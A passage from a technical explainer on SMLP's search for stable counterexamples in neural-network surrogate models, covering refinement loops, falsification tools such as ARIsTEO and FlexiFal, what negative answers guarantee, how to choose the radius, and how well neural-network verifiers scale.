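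Jia and Rinard also describe how to make the running network agree with the exact one. If every neuron output is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. Let E now be a limit on the error in computing one such sum. If s₀s₁ > 2E, the computed sum is closest to the correct multiple, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, for example, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so rounding corrects any error below 1/512. Engineers would have to train the network with these restrictions, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks much less than those of unrestricted networks.

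## What happens when the counterexample is tested on the real system?

If the system fails any of the tests in the stability region, the engineers have refuted the assertion. If it passes them all, they retrain the model on the new measurements and search again. This cycle is SMLP's *refinement loop*.

### The loop step by step

For an assertion, the loop has four steps:

1. *Search the model.* The solver looks for a stable counterexample p*, x*. If there is none, the loop ends without refuting the assertion.
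2. *Sample the system.* The engineers pick settings in the stability region of p* and run or simulate the system at each, with the input at x* or slightly away from it.
3. *Check the samples.* If the assertion fails on any of them, it is false for the system and the loop stops.
4. *Retrain.* Otherwise the engineers add the samples to the training data, perhaps with a higher weight, fit the model again and return to step 1.

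Step 2 lets the input vary, although the definition of a stable counterexample keeps it fixed. The assertion covers every legal input, so a failure at a nearby input also refutes it. Varying the input also helps if the network's predicted failure is at a slightly wrong input value, since the stability radius covers errors in the knobs but not in the input.

Measurements of the real system have errors. If the limit is 1 and the instrument is accurate to within 0.05, a reading of 1.02 could come from a true value below the limit, so the measurement should be repeated before anyone reports a failure. Errors in the settings also matter, because the samples may be used as training data. If a knob is at 7.02 but recorded as 7, the new model learns the output for 7.02 as the output for 7.

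The weights in step 4 matter when the older dataset is large. Training usually minimises an average of squared errors, so five new samples added to 1,000 older ones carry about 0.5% of the total weight. Giving each new sample a weight of 20 raises their share to about 9%. The network then fits the tested region more closely but may fit other regions less closely.

After retraining, the solver has to start its search from scratch. Each exclusion in the old search relied on a refuting point where the old network satisfied the assertion, and the new network may violate it there. The new network may also violate the assertion again at a setting where the system has just passed. The check from the 2020 experiments, which discarded any region with a contradicting sample, would catch this.

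### One pass with invented numbers

Suppose the earlier example network models a circuit that nobody measured between 5 and 9. With r = 0.5, the solver returns p* = 7, and the network's output is 1.5 throughout the region. The engineers then run the circuit at five settings. The values for the circuit and the retrained network are invented.

| Setting | First network | Circuit | Retrained network |
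|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 6.75 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 7.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The circuit stays below 1 in all five tests, so the failure does not reproduce. The network's output is too high by about 0.96 on average, nearly twice the margin of 0.5.

The retrained network follows the circuit closely in this region, but its training data still has no points between 7.5 and 9. Suppose its output now exceeds 1 for inputs from 7.6 to 8.8 and on the spike, which is too narrow to contain a stable counterexample. The stable counterexamples then lie between 8.1 and 8.3, and the solver returns 8.2.

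The engineers test the new region at 7.7, 7.95, 8.2, 8.45 and 8.7 and measure 0.81, 0.93, 1.04, 0.97 and 0.72. If their instrument is accurate enough to tell 1.04 from 1, the assertion is false for the circuit, and the loop ends after ten measurements. The network was still wrong about most of the region, but the engineers used it to find a setting where the circuit fails.

The five passes in the first region were also useful because they gave the engineers measurements from a part of the range where they had no data and the network was badly wrong. Five measurements spread over the whole range would mostly have landed where the network was already accurate.

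However, the five tests did not show that the whole region is free of faults. Even if the engineers had picked the settings at random, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that less than about 45% of the region fails. A narrow fault could remain between two of the tested settings. The solver would probably not return this region again, because the retrained network's output is low there.

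### Where the model has to be accurate

Brauße and colleagues require the model to be only accurate enough for an answer about the model to hold for the system too. At p = 3.5, the example network outputs 0. If the circuit outputs 0.6 there, the error is large but harmless, because both values are below the limit of 1. At p = 7, an error of the same size could change the result.

The loop finds only some of the network's important errors. If the network violates the assertion in a wide region where the system satisfies it, the solver can propose that region, and the tests then expose the error. But the solver does not propose regions where the network satisfies the assertion, so they go untested even if the system fails there. For example, a fault in the circuit at 3.5 would stay hidden as long as the network's output there was low. The loop is therefore better suited to finding failures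 than to showing that there are none.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older method from formal verification, avoids this weakness. It also searches a simplified model, checks each counterexample on the original system and refines the model if the counterexample is false. But its simplified model usually allows every behaviour of the original, so if the model has no counterexample, neither does the original. A network trained on samples doesn't guarantee this.

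### ARIsTEO and the satellite

The best-documented loop of this kind is ARIsTEO, a testing tool that Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) present in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*. A cyber-physical system is a machine controlled by software, such as a car or a satellite. Engineers often test a detailed simulation of the machine first, but one run can take hours. ARIsTEO therefore learns a faster model, called a *surrogate*, from a single run of the simulation.

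ARIsTEO searches the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement, then runs the simulation with that input. If the simulation does not reproduce the violation, ARIsTEO adds the run to the training data, refits the surrogate and searches again. The search uses randomised testing rather than an SMT solver. It returns one test input with no stability condition, so each round tests the original once instead of at several points across a region.

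Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, a tool that searches the simulation directly. They used five small simulations because the comparison would have taken about 50 years on the satellite model. To give both tools similar amounts of time, they allowed ARIsTEO between 5 and 15 rounds and S-Taliro between 7 and 19 runs. They repeated each setup 100 times. The table gives the average share of repetitions in which each tool found a real violation.

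| Simulation | ARIsTEO | S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care device | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, version 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, version 2 | 7% | 8% |

Across all five, ARIsTEO succeeded in about 48% of the repetitions and S-Taliro in about 24%. The paper describes this as 24% more violations, but the difference is in percentage points, so ARIsTEO found about twice as many. It also needed less time, averaging 19 hours compared with 25. The researchers estimated these times from the number of rounds, using the satellite model's running times.

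The surrogate gave no advantage on the smart-home simulations. Menghi and colleagues point out that these simulations have more outputs and shorter runs than the others, which makes an accurate surrogate harder to build.

The satellite model came from LuxSpace, a company in Luxembourg. The model simulates 24 hours of flight in about an hour and a half. One requirement was that the satellite never point more than two degrees away from its target, and two others were stricter versions of it. ARIsTEO found a real violation for each requirement under both input ranges the researchers tried, in about four hours each. S-Taliro found none for the two stricter requirements in the same time.

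ARIsTEO found all these violations in the first round, without having to refine its surrogate, so the satellite study supports searching a surrogate but provides no evidence about refinement. One run was probably enough because it recorded about 2.8 million time steps. In SMLP, each circuit measurement gives the outputs for only one combination of settings and inputs, so a circuit model is likely to need more tests and more retraining.

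### How many failures are false alarms?

ARIsTEO's results don't include a count of false alarms. Kundu and colleagues report one for NNFal, the neural-network half of their tool FlexiFal. NNFal trains a ReLU network on simulated runs of a machine and searches it with either a verifier or an attack algorithm. It then checks each counterexample on the simulator. If the counterexample is false, NNFal excludes that point and searches the network again without retraining it.

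They tried 37 requirements, 13 of which had a form that NNFal cannot handle. NNFal found a real violation for 14 of the other 24 and ran out of time or memory on most of the rest. For six of the 14, neither the fastest attack algorithm nor the fastest verifier raised a false alarm before finding a real violation. For the other eight, the table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the largest number of false alarms before a real violation.

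| Requirement | Attack: successes | Attack: false alarms | Verifier: successes | Verifier: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Oscillator 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Navigation 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Navigation 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cruise control | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Transmission 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Transmission 6c | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |

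These counts are lower than the argument for stability might suggest. Many of NNFal's counterexamples reproduced at the first attempt, although NNFal does not require them to be stable. But the networks for these 14 requirements were each trained on 6 to 33 million rows of data, far more than engineers could collect by hand on a test bench. The counts also leave out false alarms in runs that never found a real violation, so they do not give the overall share of counterexamples that were false.

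NNFal may have produced more false alarms because it excludes only single points. After rejecting one point in a false region, it can return a neighbouring point from the same region. SMLP's loop instead retrains the model on several samples, which should correct the whole region at once.

DTFal, the other half of FlexiFal, is closer to SMLP in this respect because it tests whole regions, using the decision-tree method described in an earlier section. With at most one retraining, it found real violations for 33 of the 37 requirements, including 23 of the 24 that NNFal could handle. Kundu and colleagues conclude that DTFal is more effective than NNFal, but testing whole regions may not be the reason, since DTFal also uses a different kind of model and trains a new one for each requirement.

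Surrogates remain common in this field. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists eight tools with results in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition. At least four of them (ARIsTEO, FlexiFal, FalCAuN and FReaK) learn a model of the system, and one only tests random inputs. FlexiFal's results came from DTFal.

FReaK learns a linear model of how the machine's state evolves. In the 2024 results that Kundu and colleagues reproduce, it needed an average of three simulations to find a violation of the first requirement of a car-following benchmark, so it averaged at most two false alarms per run. DTFal needed about 170 simulations, many of them for training data. But FReaK found no violation on an F-16 aircraft benchmark, where DTFal succeeded in all ten runs.

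In all these studies the "real system" is a simulation, so the results measure how often a failure of the surrogate reproduces on a more detailed model. A simulation usually returns the same output each time, and its settings are exactly those the researchers enter. On hardware, drifting settings and differences between the simulation and the device can cause further mismatches.

### Evidence for SMLP's own loop

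There is much less evidence for SMLP's loop. In the tool paper, Brauße and colleagues report that Intel has used SMLP on problems with 5 to 20 variables, and they mention ten datasets. They do not say how many of the failures found on a model reproduced on hardware, or compare stable counterexamples with unstable ones. No published study seems to have made that comparison, so the claim that stable counterexamples reproduce more often rests on the argument in the manual.

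The 2020 and 2022 experiments don't show whether stable counterexamples lead to real failures more often than plain ones, because their only check against the system used existing training samples. A simulator would be enough for a first comparison. Researchers could collect plain and stable counterexamples from the same network, run the same number of simulations around each, and count how many lead to a real failure. The number of simulations has to be equal because a stable counterexample tested at ten settings would have more chances to produce a failure than a plain one tested at a single point. Researchers could start with the datasets and networks that Kundu and colleagues have published, though only some of the networks are available.

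### From a failing region to its cause

Once engineers have reproduced a failure, they want to know its cause. A single failing point helps little, because it gives a value for every knob without showing which ones matter. Brauße and colleagues therefore also use stable regions of failure for *root-cause analysis*. If the model fails throughout a region, the failure does not depend on one exact combination of values.

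To see which knob matters, the engineers can give each knob its own radius. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with two knobs, each between 0 and 10, fails at p₁ = 7 and p₂ = 3. The engineers widen the region one knob at a time and use certify mode to check whether the point is still stable. It stays stable when p₂ covers its whole range and p₁ varies by up to 0.6, but not when p₁ varies by 0.7. The second knob therefore cannot repair the failure while the first stays within 0.6 of 7, so the first knob is the one to investigate.

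This result is about the model, but the engineers can check it with a few runs of the real system. They keep p₁ at 7 and run the system with p₂ at 0 and then at 10. If both runs fail, they put p₂ back to 3 and move p₁ well outside the region. If the system now passes, the tests support the explanation.

A box-shaped region can fail to show that a failure depends on two knobs together. If a circuit fails whenever p₁ + p₂ exceeds 12, it fails at (8, 8), and lowering either knob by at least 4 repairs it. Widening the region one knob at a time makes both knobs look equally important but doesn't show that the failure depends on their sum. The region also doesn't show whether the free input matters, unless the engineers declare it as a knob.

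A decision tree provides a similar explanation more directly, because the path to each of its boxes is a list of conditions. In an example from Kundu and colleagues, a system should keep the variable x above 0, and the path to the box where the tree predicts failure reduces to "phi is at most 4.18". This condition involves only phi, so phi is the natural variable to examine first. However, the tree may omit another variable that matters if that variable hardly changed in the training runs.

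A failing region also gives engineers more failures to compare. On the F-16 benchmark, which requires that the aircraft not hit the ground, DTFal found its first violation after 400 simulations. It had found 50 after 500, so about half of the additional runs ended in a crash.

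## What does it mean if no stable counterexample is found?

A negative answer means the solver found no region of the chosen size in which the model violates the assertion at every point. This doesn't prove the assertion, because the model may still violate it in smaller regions, and the system may fail where the model does not.

SMLP can report the status "FAIL" for two different results, which an engineer can't tell apart from the status alone. Brauße and colleagues show both in a sample results file in the manual. If the field "query_feasible" is false, the solver found no counterexample, stable or otherwise, so the assertion holds for the model at every permitted setting and input. If that field is true and "query_stable" is false, the model has ordinary counterexamples but no stable one. On the example network, the assertion N(p) ≤ 2 gives the first result at any radius, and N(p) ≤ 1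 gives the second at r = 1.5.

### Four ways to miss a failure

*The failure is narrower than the region.* The plateau violates N(p) ≤ 1 from about 5.667 to 8.333, so a region that fits inside it can have a radius of at most about 1.333. At r = 1.5, every region around a violating point also contains a setting where the assertion holds. The search therefore correctly finds no stable counterexample, although the network violates the assertion over more than a quarter of the knob's range.

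*The tolerance δ excludes a borderline solution.* With r = 1.33, stable counterexamples exist only between about 6.997 and 7.003. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the solver first proposes 6 and refutes it with 5.666, where the output is 0.999. The algorithm then excludes every centre within 1.34 of 5.666. This rules out everything up to 7.006, including all the stable counterexamples. The region around any candidate further right extends past the other end of the plateau, so the search finds no stable counterexample.

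*The model lacks a failure that the system has.* For example, the assertion that the output is at most 1.6 has no stable counterexample with r = 0.5, because the network exceeds 1.6 only on the spike. If the circuit's output on the plateau is 1.7, the circuit violates the assertion across the plateau, but the search can't find this fault because the network's output there is 0.2 too low. Brauße and colleagues point out that the engineers don't know where in the input space such a discrepancy lies.

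If the solver runs out of time, there is no answer. SMLP's certify and verify modes have a separate status, "UNKNOWN", for runs that end before reaching a result. An unfinished search can miss a solution that exists. In optimisation experiments by Brauße and colleagues from 2022, the solver alone proposed 1,446 candidates for model 5 in two days and refuted every one. A stable region with a better output did exist, and the version with Bayesian optimisation reached the best possible bound, 1, in about 18 minutes.

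### What the negative answer guarantees

In their 2020 paper, Brauße and colleagues call the negative answer "δ-unsatisfiable" and define it as having no solution at radius r + δ. For a search without free inputs, this means that every permitted setting has another permitted setting within r + δ at which the model satisfies the assertion. In the borderline case above, r + δ is 1.34, and the network has no stable counterexample at that radius, but the answer does not establish whether it has one at 1.33.

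The guarantee is slightly weaker when the inputs are free, because the exclusions also cover inputs within δ of the one the solver tried. A negative answer then rules out only failures that persist for all settings within r + δ and all inputs within δ.

A procedure is *δ-complete* if it always ends with one of two answers, one exact and the other correct up to δ. When a case satisfies the conditions for both answers, the procedure may give either. At r = 1.33, for example, a solver that tries 7 first returns it as a stable counterexample, while one that tries 6 first may report that there is none, and both results are correct by the definition.

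*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced the idea to handle formulas with functions such as the sine, for which no algorithm can always decide satisfiability exactly. Its procedures may therefore relax the formula a little, for example by replacing x = 0 with |x| ≤ δ. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. The answer "δ-satisfiable" means that the relaxed formula has one, but the original may not.

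GearSAT-δ's stable counterexamples are exact, but its negative answers are approximate. This reverses the guarantee of older δ-complete procedures. When those are used to search for faults, "unsatisfiable" proves that the model has none, and the risk is a false alarm. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) notes that such a false alarm at least reveals a fragile formula, one whose truth a small perturbation can change. In GearSAT-δ, the corresponding error is a missed fault, from which the engineer learns nothing.

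The two kinds of approximation can also combine. For a model with curved activation functions, GearSAT-δ may have to rely on a solver of the older kind. When searching for a refuting point, that solver may return a setting where the output is 1.0005 and the assertion only nearly holds. The algorithm would then exclude centres without good reason. This makes negative answers even weaker, but stable counterexamples remain trustworthy because the algorithm accepts one only after an exact "unsatisfiable".

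Brauße and colleagues write that their application can tolerate the approximation's loss of borderline solutions. They were looking for good settings, and a designer gives up little if the search misses one that is only just stable. Missing a fault is worse, but this is easy to avoid by searching with radius r − δ, which can't exclude anything that is stable at r. With a radius of 1.32 and δ = 0.01, for example, no refuting point on the example network can exclude 7, so the search will find a counterexample if the solver answers every query.

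### Strengthening the assertion

The manual suggests two remedies for a negative answer, which engineers can combine. One is to *strengthen* the assertion, for instance from y ≥ 3 to y ≥ 3.01. Every output below 3 violates both versions, but an output of 3.005 violates only the stronger one. A search with the stronger assertion can therefore find everything the original search could, and possibly more.

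Strengthening an upper limit means lowering it. In the example with the limit 1.6, lowering it to 1.4 makes the whole flat top of the plateau a violation, and the search returns a point between about 6.43 and 7.57. The engineers then test the circuit in that region against the *original* limit. If its output is 1.7, they have found the fault that the network did not reproduce.

Strengthening also widens the violating regions. If the output rises with slope s at the edge of a fault, lowering the limit by t moves that edge outwards by t/s. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.7 moves each edge of the plateau by 0.2, but moves each edge of the spike, where the slope is 20, by only 0.015. The search therefore needs much less strengthening to find broad, gentle faults than to find spikes.

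However, some of the new counterexamples don't violate the original assertion even on the model. If the circuit's plateau is at 1.5, as the network predicts, every test around 7 stays within the limit of 1.6, and the engineers have wasted time on a false alarm. They would have had a reason to test there only if they suspected that the model's predictions were too low.

How far to strengthen the assertion depends on that suspicion. If the engineers knew that the system's output was never more than e above the model's, they could lower the limit L to L − e and search again. If the model then had no violations, stable or not, the system would satisfy the original assertion everywhere. If the model had violations but no stable ones, every region of radius r + δ would contain a setting where the system satisfies the original assertion (again assuming no free inputs). This is the closest a negative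 answer can come to a proof about the system, but it requires a bound on the model's error at every point, and the scores SMLP reports are averages.

Strengthening also cannot uncover every hidden fault. If the circuit fails at 3.5, where the network outputs 0, the engineers would have to lower the limit below 0 to find this fault. The network's output is never negative, so every setting would then be a counterexample and the search would no longer narrow down where the fault is.

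### Shrinking the region

The other remedy is to reduce the radius r. A counterexample that is stable at one radius is also stable at every smaller one, so reducing r can add stable counterexamples but cannot remove any. The table compares the remedies on the example network.

| Assertion | r | Stable counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| N(p) ≤ 1 | 1.5 | none |
| N(p) ≤ 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.967 to 7.033 |
| N(p) ≤ 1 | 1.3 | 6.967 to 7.033 |
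| N(p) ≤ 1 | 0.04 | 5.707 to 8.293, and 1.99 to 2.01 |

The first two changes happen to give the same range. In the last row, the region is small enough to fit in the spike as well, and the solver may return the spike first.

Every counterexample added by shrinking the region is a real violation on the model, while some of those added by strengthening are not. But the violations that shrinking adds are narrow, so they are more likely to be quirks of the network. If a fault's location in the network is slightly wrong, a smaller region is also less likely to include its true location.

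The search may also take longer, because each refuting point now rules out fewer centres. With six knobs, halving r (and δ with it) cuts the volume each point excludes to 1/64. But there are also more solutions to find, which could make the search shorter instead.

Brauße and colleagues allow engineers to keep strengthening and shrinking as long as tests on the system fail to reproduce a violation. They don't give a stopping rule. A sensible rule would be to stop strengthening at the largest output error the engineers consider plausible, and to stop shrinking when the region no longer covers the tolerance of the parts.

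### When narrow failures matter

Whether narrow failures can be dismissed depends on the number of knobs and the number of units. Dismissing them seems reasonable when the knobs drift, because a circuit whose settings change with temperature will rarely stay at one exact combination. But suppose the spike is real, the designers choose the setting 2, and manufacturing spreads the actual values evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. A tenth of the units will fall between 1.95 and 2.05 and fail, which is 100 boards in a batch of 1,000. If a failure requires six independent knobs to fall within such a window at once, it affects only one unit in a million.

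Verify mode is the better tool for a design already chosen, because it reports a failure anywhere in the region, however narrow.

The argument changes more fundamentally when an attacker can choose the input. Suppose the knob in the example is a digital register that accepts values in steps of 0.01. Of its 1,001 possible values, nine lie on the spike and violate N(p) ≤ 1. Random drift would seldom land on one of these, but someone with write access can try every value and then keep the register at a violating one, such as 2. A stability radius therefore makes no sense for an input that an attacker controls exactly.

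The manual mentions adversaries as one possible cause of a knob moving away from its intended value. This threat fits verify mode better than it fits a search for stable counterexamples, because in verify mode the engineer wants every setting within the attacker's reach to be safe.

The definition still covers precise attacks through the free inputs, because x* stays fixed while the knobs vary. If one exact digital message crashes a device throughout the tolerance of its parts, the message and the intended setting form a stable counterexample, even if every other message is harmless. Engineers should therefore be cautious about declaring such an input as a knob, since requiring stability within a radius around it would hide the attack.

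Even so, the search misses an attacker who can adapt. In the earlier example, the output is the distance between p and x and must be at least 0.5. There is no stable counterexample at r = 1, but an attacker who can measure p as it drifts can send x = p each time and always succeed.

### Reporting unstable counterexamples as well

Filtering by stability saves bench time. Running a network takes almost no resources, but bench time is scarce, and a solver can produce thousands of unstable points. In the two-day run on model 5, all 1,446 candidates were unstable. Testing them all on the bench would be a poor use of time, especially if many come from the same few spikes.

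But discarding all the unstable points goes too far. The solver has already found them, so keeping a few takes no extra work, and "the model has only narrow violations" is much more informative than "FAIL". In the manual's sample file, the entry for a violation that is not stable contains no values, so the engineers don't learn where to look. When the network is the product, a narrow violation that survives rounding is a fault in the product, and there is little reason to filter it out.

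A reasonable compromise is to report each counterexample with its approximate stable radius, which certify mode can supply. For the point 2, the check fails at radii of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 and succeeds at 0.03125, so the point's stable radius is between about 0.03 and 0.06. The engineers can test the widest failures first and decide where to stop. They can test a narrow one earlier if an attacker could reach it or if it lies close to the settings they intend to use.

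### Choosing the radius

The natural starting point for choosing a radius is the measured tolerance of each knob. Brauße and colleagues explain that the value applied to an analog pin always differs a little from the value the system samples, and that the errors in applying and sampling may not cancel. If each error can reach 0.05, the radius has to be 0.1. The error of analog equipment can grow with the intended value, which is why most radii in the Intel experiments were relative.

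Rounding the radius up is cautious in verify mode, but it makes a failure harder to find in a search for stable counterexamples. An engineer who doubles the radius to be safe may therefore get a reassuring negative answer only because the radius is larger.

One option is to run the search at several radii. On the example network with δ = 0.01, the search finds a stable counterexample at radii 0.5 and 1, none at 2 or 1.5, and one at 1.25. The widest region in which the network fails throughout therefore has a radius between 1.25 and 1.51 (the true value is about 1.333). A negative answer thus gives an upper limit on the width of the model's failures, which the engineers can compare with their tolerances. With several knobs, they can multiply all the radii by a common factor to keep the proportions of the region.

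SMLP's specification file can affect the region without changing r. A constraint under "eta" applies only to the centre, whereas constraints under "alpha" and the knobs' ranges also apply to the perturbed settings. A design rule therefore belongs under "eta", with a wider range for the knob, and a physical stop belongs in the range or under "alpha". The manual's sample file gives a knob that takes only whole numbers a radius of 0.2, which has no effect if the perturbed values must also be whole numbers.

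### Knobs that drift together

Using a box-shaped region means assuming that each knob can deviate independently of the others, which is often false. For example, two resistors from the same batch may both be too large, and two neighbouring parts warm up together.

Suppose a circuit has two knobs that can each drift by up to 0.5, but whose deviations never differ by more than 0.1, and the assertion fails whenever the knobs are less than 0.3 apart. If the designers set both knobs to 5, the assertion fails on every unit, because drift can separate the knobs by at most 0.1.

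A search with a box of radius 0.5 finds no stable counterexample here. The box around (5, 5) includes the corner (5.5, 4.5), where the knob settings differ by 1 and the assertion holds, and every other candidate is ruled out by a similar point. About 81% of the box consists of combinations that never occur, and some of these cause the search to miss a fault that affects every unit.

If the box contains every deviation that occurs, a counterexample that is stable on the box is also stable on the real deviations. When the box is too large, a stable counterexample is therefore still valid, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists for the real deviations. In verify mode, an oversized box can cause false alarms, because the solver may reject a design over a corner that no unit can reach. Bench tests have the same problem, since a failure at an impossible combination refutes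 the assertion as written but will never affect a customer.

The definition of θ allows better shapes. For the two resistors, one would keep the two limits of 0.5 and add

|(p₁′ − p₁) − (p₂′ − p₂)| ≤ 0.1,

which amounts to two more linear inequalities. The search still ends. In the 2022 version of the algorithm by Brauße and colleagues, a refuting point excludes every centre that lies within δ of some setting whose region contains the point. This includes everything within δ of the candidate just refuted, so new candidates are always more than δ away from the old ones, whatever the shape of the region.

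In the specification file, however, engineers can set only a radius for each knob. They can work around this by changing the variables before they train the model. If they replace the two resistor values with their average and their difference, they can give the average a radius of 0.5 and the difference a radius of 0.1. The region is still a box in the new variables, but it is a narrow strip along the diagonal in the old ones. The setting (5, 5) has an average of 5 and a difference of 0. The difference stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the region, so the assertion fails everywhere in it and (5, 5) is a stable counterexample.

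## Can stable counterexamples be found for large networks?

For a large network, it is much easier to find one stable counterexample than to show there are none. An engineer can find a counterexample with a fast search that offers no guarantees, then use a verifier to check the region around it. GearSAT-δ gives an answer whether or not a stable counterexample exists, but its published uses involve only about 5 to 20 variables.

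### Why the search is expensive

Even an ordinary counterexample can be hard to find. Duong and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Realistic image networks have tens of thousands of neurons, and each can double the number of cases to consider.

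A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, a puzzle might have variables a, b and c, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and include the condition "a or b or not c". The neuron R(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition is false and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, the network can have an output y₁ equal to 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every condition is true. A second output, y₂, is the sum of R(x) − R(2x − 1) over all variables x. It is 0 when every variable is 0 or 1, and positive when any lies in between. Finding an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore solves the puzzle.

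One of the test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* consists of 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Four tools solved all 100, so such networks are usually easier than the worst case. None of the counterexamples is stable at any positive radius, because the slightest change to a variable makes y₂ positive. But requiring stability wouldn't make these networks easy for GearSAT-δ, because it would have to solve the puzzle to get its first candidate.

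Requiring stability makes the search harder, because confirming that one point is stable is as hard as proving an ordinary assertion, and the solver may have to check many candidates. Problems of the form "is there a point such that, for every point near it, …?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Even a solver that answered every ordinary query instantly might need exponentially many queries.

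The number of excluded regions shows where the growth comes from. If each of k knobs has a range of width w, each exclusion covers a box at most 2(r + δ) wide in every direction, so covering the whole range takes at least

(w / (2(r + δ)))ᵏ

exclusions. For knobs between 0 and 10, with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 90,000 for 5 knobs and 7 × 10¹⁹ for 20. A real search only has to cover the parts where the assertion fails, and in the detailed results from Intel it never needed more than 3,449 refuting points. But a small grey picture has 784 pixels. If each can be perturbed by one brightness level out of 255, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰.

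Brauße and colleagues describe their datasets as small but representative of the input and output devices they model at Intel. For systems with hundreds of inputs, SMLP can first select a subset of variables informative about the output that don't duplicate one another. This makes the search feasible, but a stable counterexample then covers drift only in the selected variables. If the system also depends on an omitted variable, the failure may disappear when that variable changes.

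### What current verifiers can handle

In the main track of the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, and NeuralSAT solved 78%. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample within the time limit. The table shows some of the results.

| Test problem | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
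|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 68.5% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 68% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 83.3% |

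The largest network was not the hardest. Some of its 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters, but they multiply and divide intermediate values, operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. In another test, on networks that describe a flying robot and have just 275 parameters, two tools solved all 80 problems and no other tool solved more than 11%.

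The overall percentages also depend on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers, but the designers of the three tests with 3,072 or 9,408 inputs had removed many easy cases. In a separate experiment, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image networks, and about 5% timed out. The researchers had trained these networks in a way that makes proofs easier. On one type of network, widening the layers raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

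Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not ranked in 2025 or 2026, so it has no comparable figures. NeuralSAT came second of seven tools in the 2025 ranking by Kaulen and colleagues and fourth of thirteen in 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026.

A false proof would be particularly harmful here because it could make an unstable point appear stable. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 vision-transformer problems, although α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No other tool's result contradicted this, but the designers had removed the cases where an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the test may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition provides only weak evidence for it.

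### Attacking first and proving afterwards

The cheaper route to a stable counterexample has three steps:

1. *Attack.* A gradient search starts at a random point, calculates how the output changes with each input, and repeatedly takes a small step that makes the violation worse.
2. *Prove.* A verifier searches a box around the point for a refuting point.
3. *Shrink or move.* If the verifier finds one or runs out of time, the engineer tries a smaller box or a different centre.

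On the example network, an attack that starts between 1.9 and 2.1 climbs the spike. One that starts between 5 and 9 climbs to the edge of the plateau, at 6 or 8, unless it is already on the plateau. Everywhere else, the output is flat at 0, so the attack has no slope to follow. With uniformly random starting points, about 95% of the successful attacks therefore end on the plateau. The solver's simplex method is not biased toward wide faults in this way.

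Suppose the attack ends at 6 and the engineer needs a radius of 0.5. The verifier might refute stability at that radius by finding the point 5.6. The proof succeeds at a radius of 0.25, but that is only half the required radius. Moving the centre to 6.2 works better because that point is stable at the full radius.

An engineer has to fix the smallest acceptable radius before the search. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so every point with an output strictly above the limit is stable at some positive radius. An engineer who keeps shrinking the box until the proof succeeds could prove that 1.9501, on the edge of the spike, is stable, but only within a radius of 0.00009.

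The width of the box that the verifier can prove stable depends on how it calculates bounds. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each neuron separately. For the box from 6.5 to 7.5 on the example network, the first neuron's output lies between 4.6 and 5.6, the second's between 4.5 and 5.5, and so on. Combining the worst cases gives an output between −40 and 43, although the true output is 1.5 throughout the box. The calculated range is so wide because the method ignores that all the neurons receive the same p. Around 7, it can prove stability only for radii below about 0.006.

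CROWN and its successors keep each neuron's output as a linear expression in p instead. In this box every active neuron is linear, so the terms cancel and the result is exactly 1.5. In a wider box, where the neurons that switch on at 6 and 8 are each active in only part of the range, the method replaces their bent graphs with straight lines that lie above them. For radii between 1 and 4/3, this gives

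N(p) ≥ 3 − 1.5r,

which is above 1 for every radius below 4/3. That happens to be the true stable radius of the point 7. In larger networks the straight lines usually lose some precision, and α,β-CROWN then splits the problem into cases, for example one with a neuron active and one with it inactive, and bounds each case separately.

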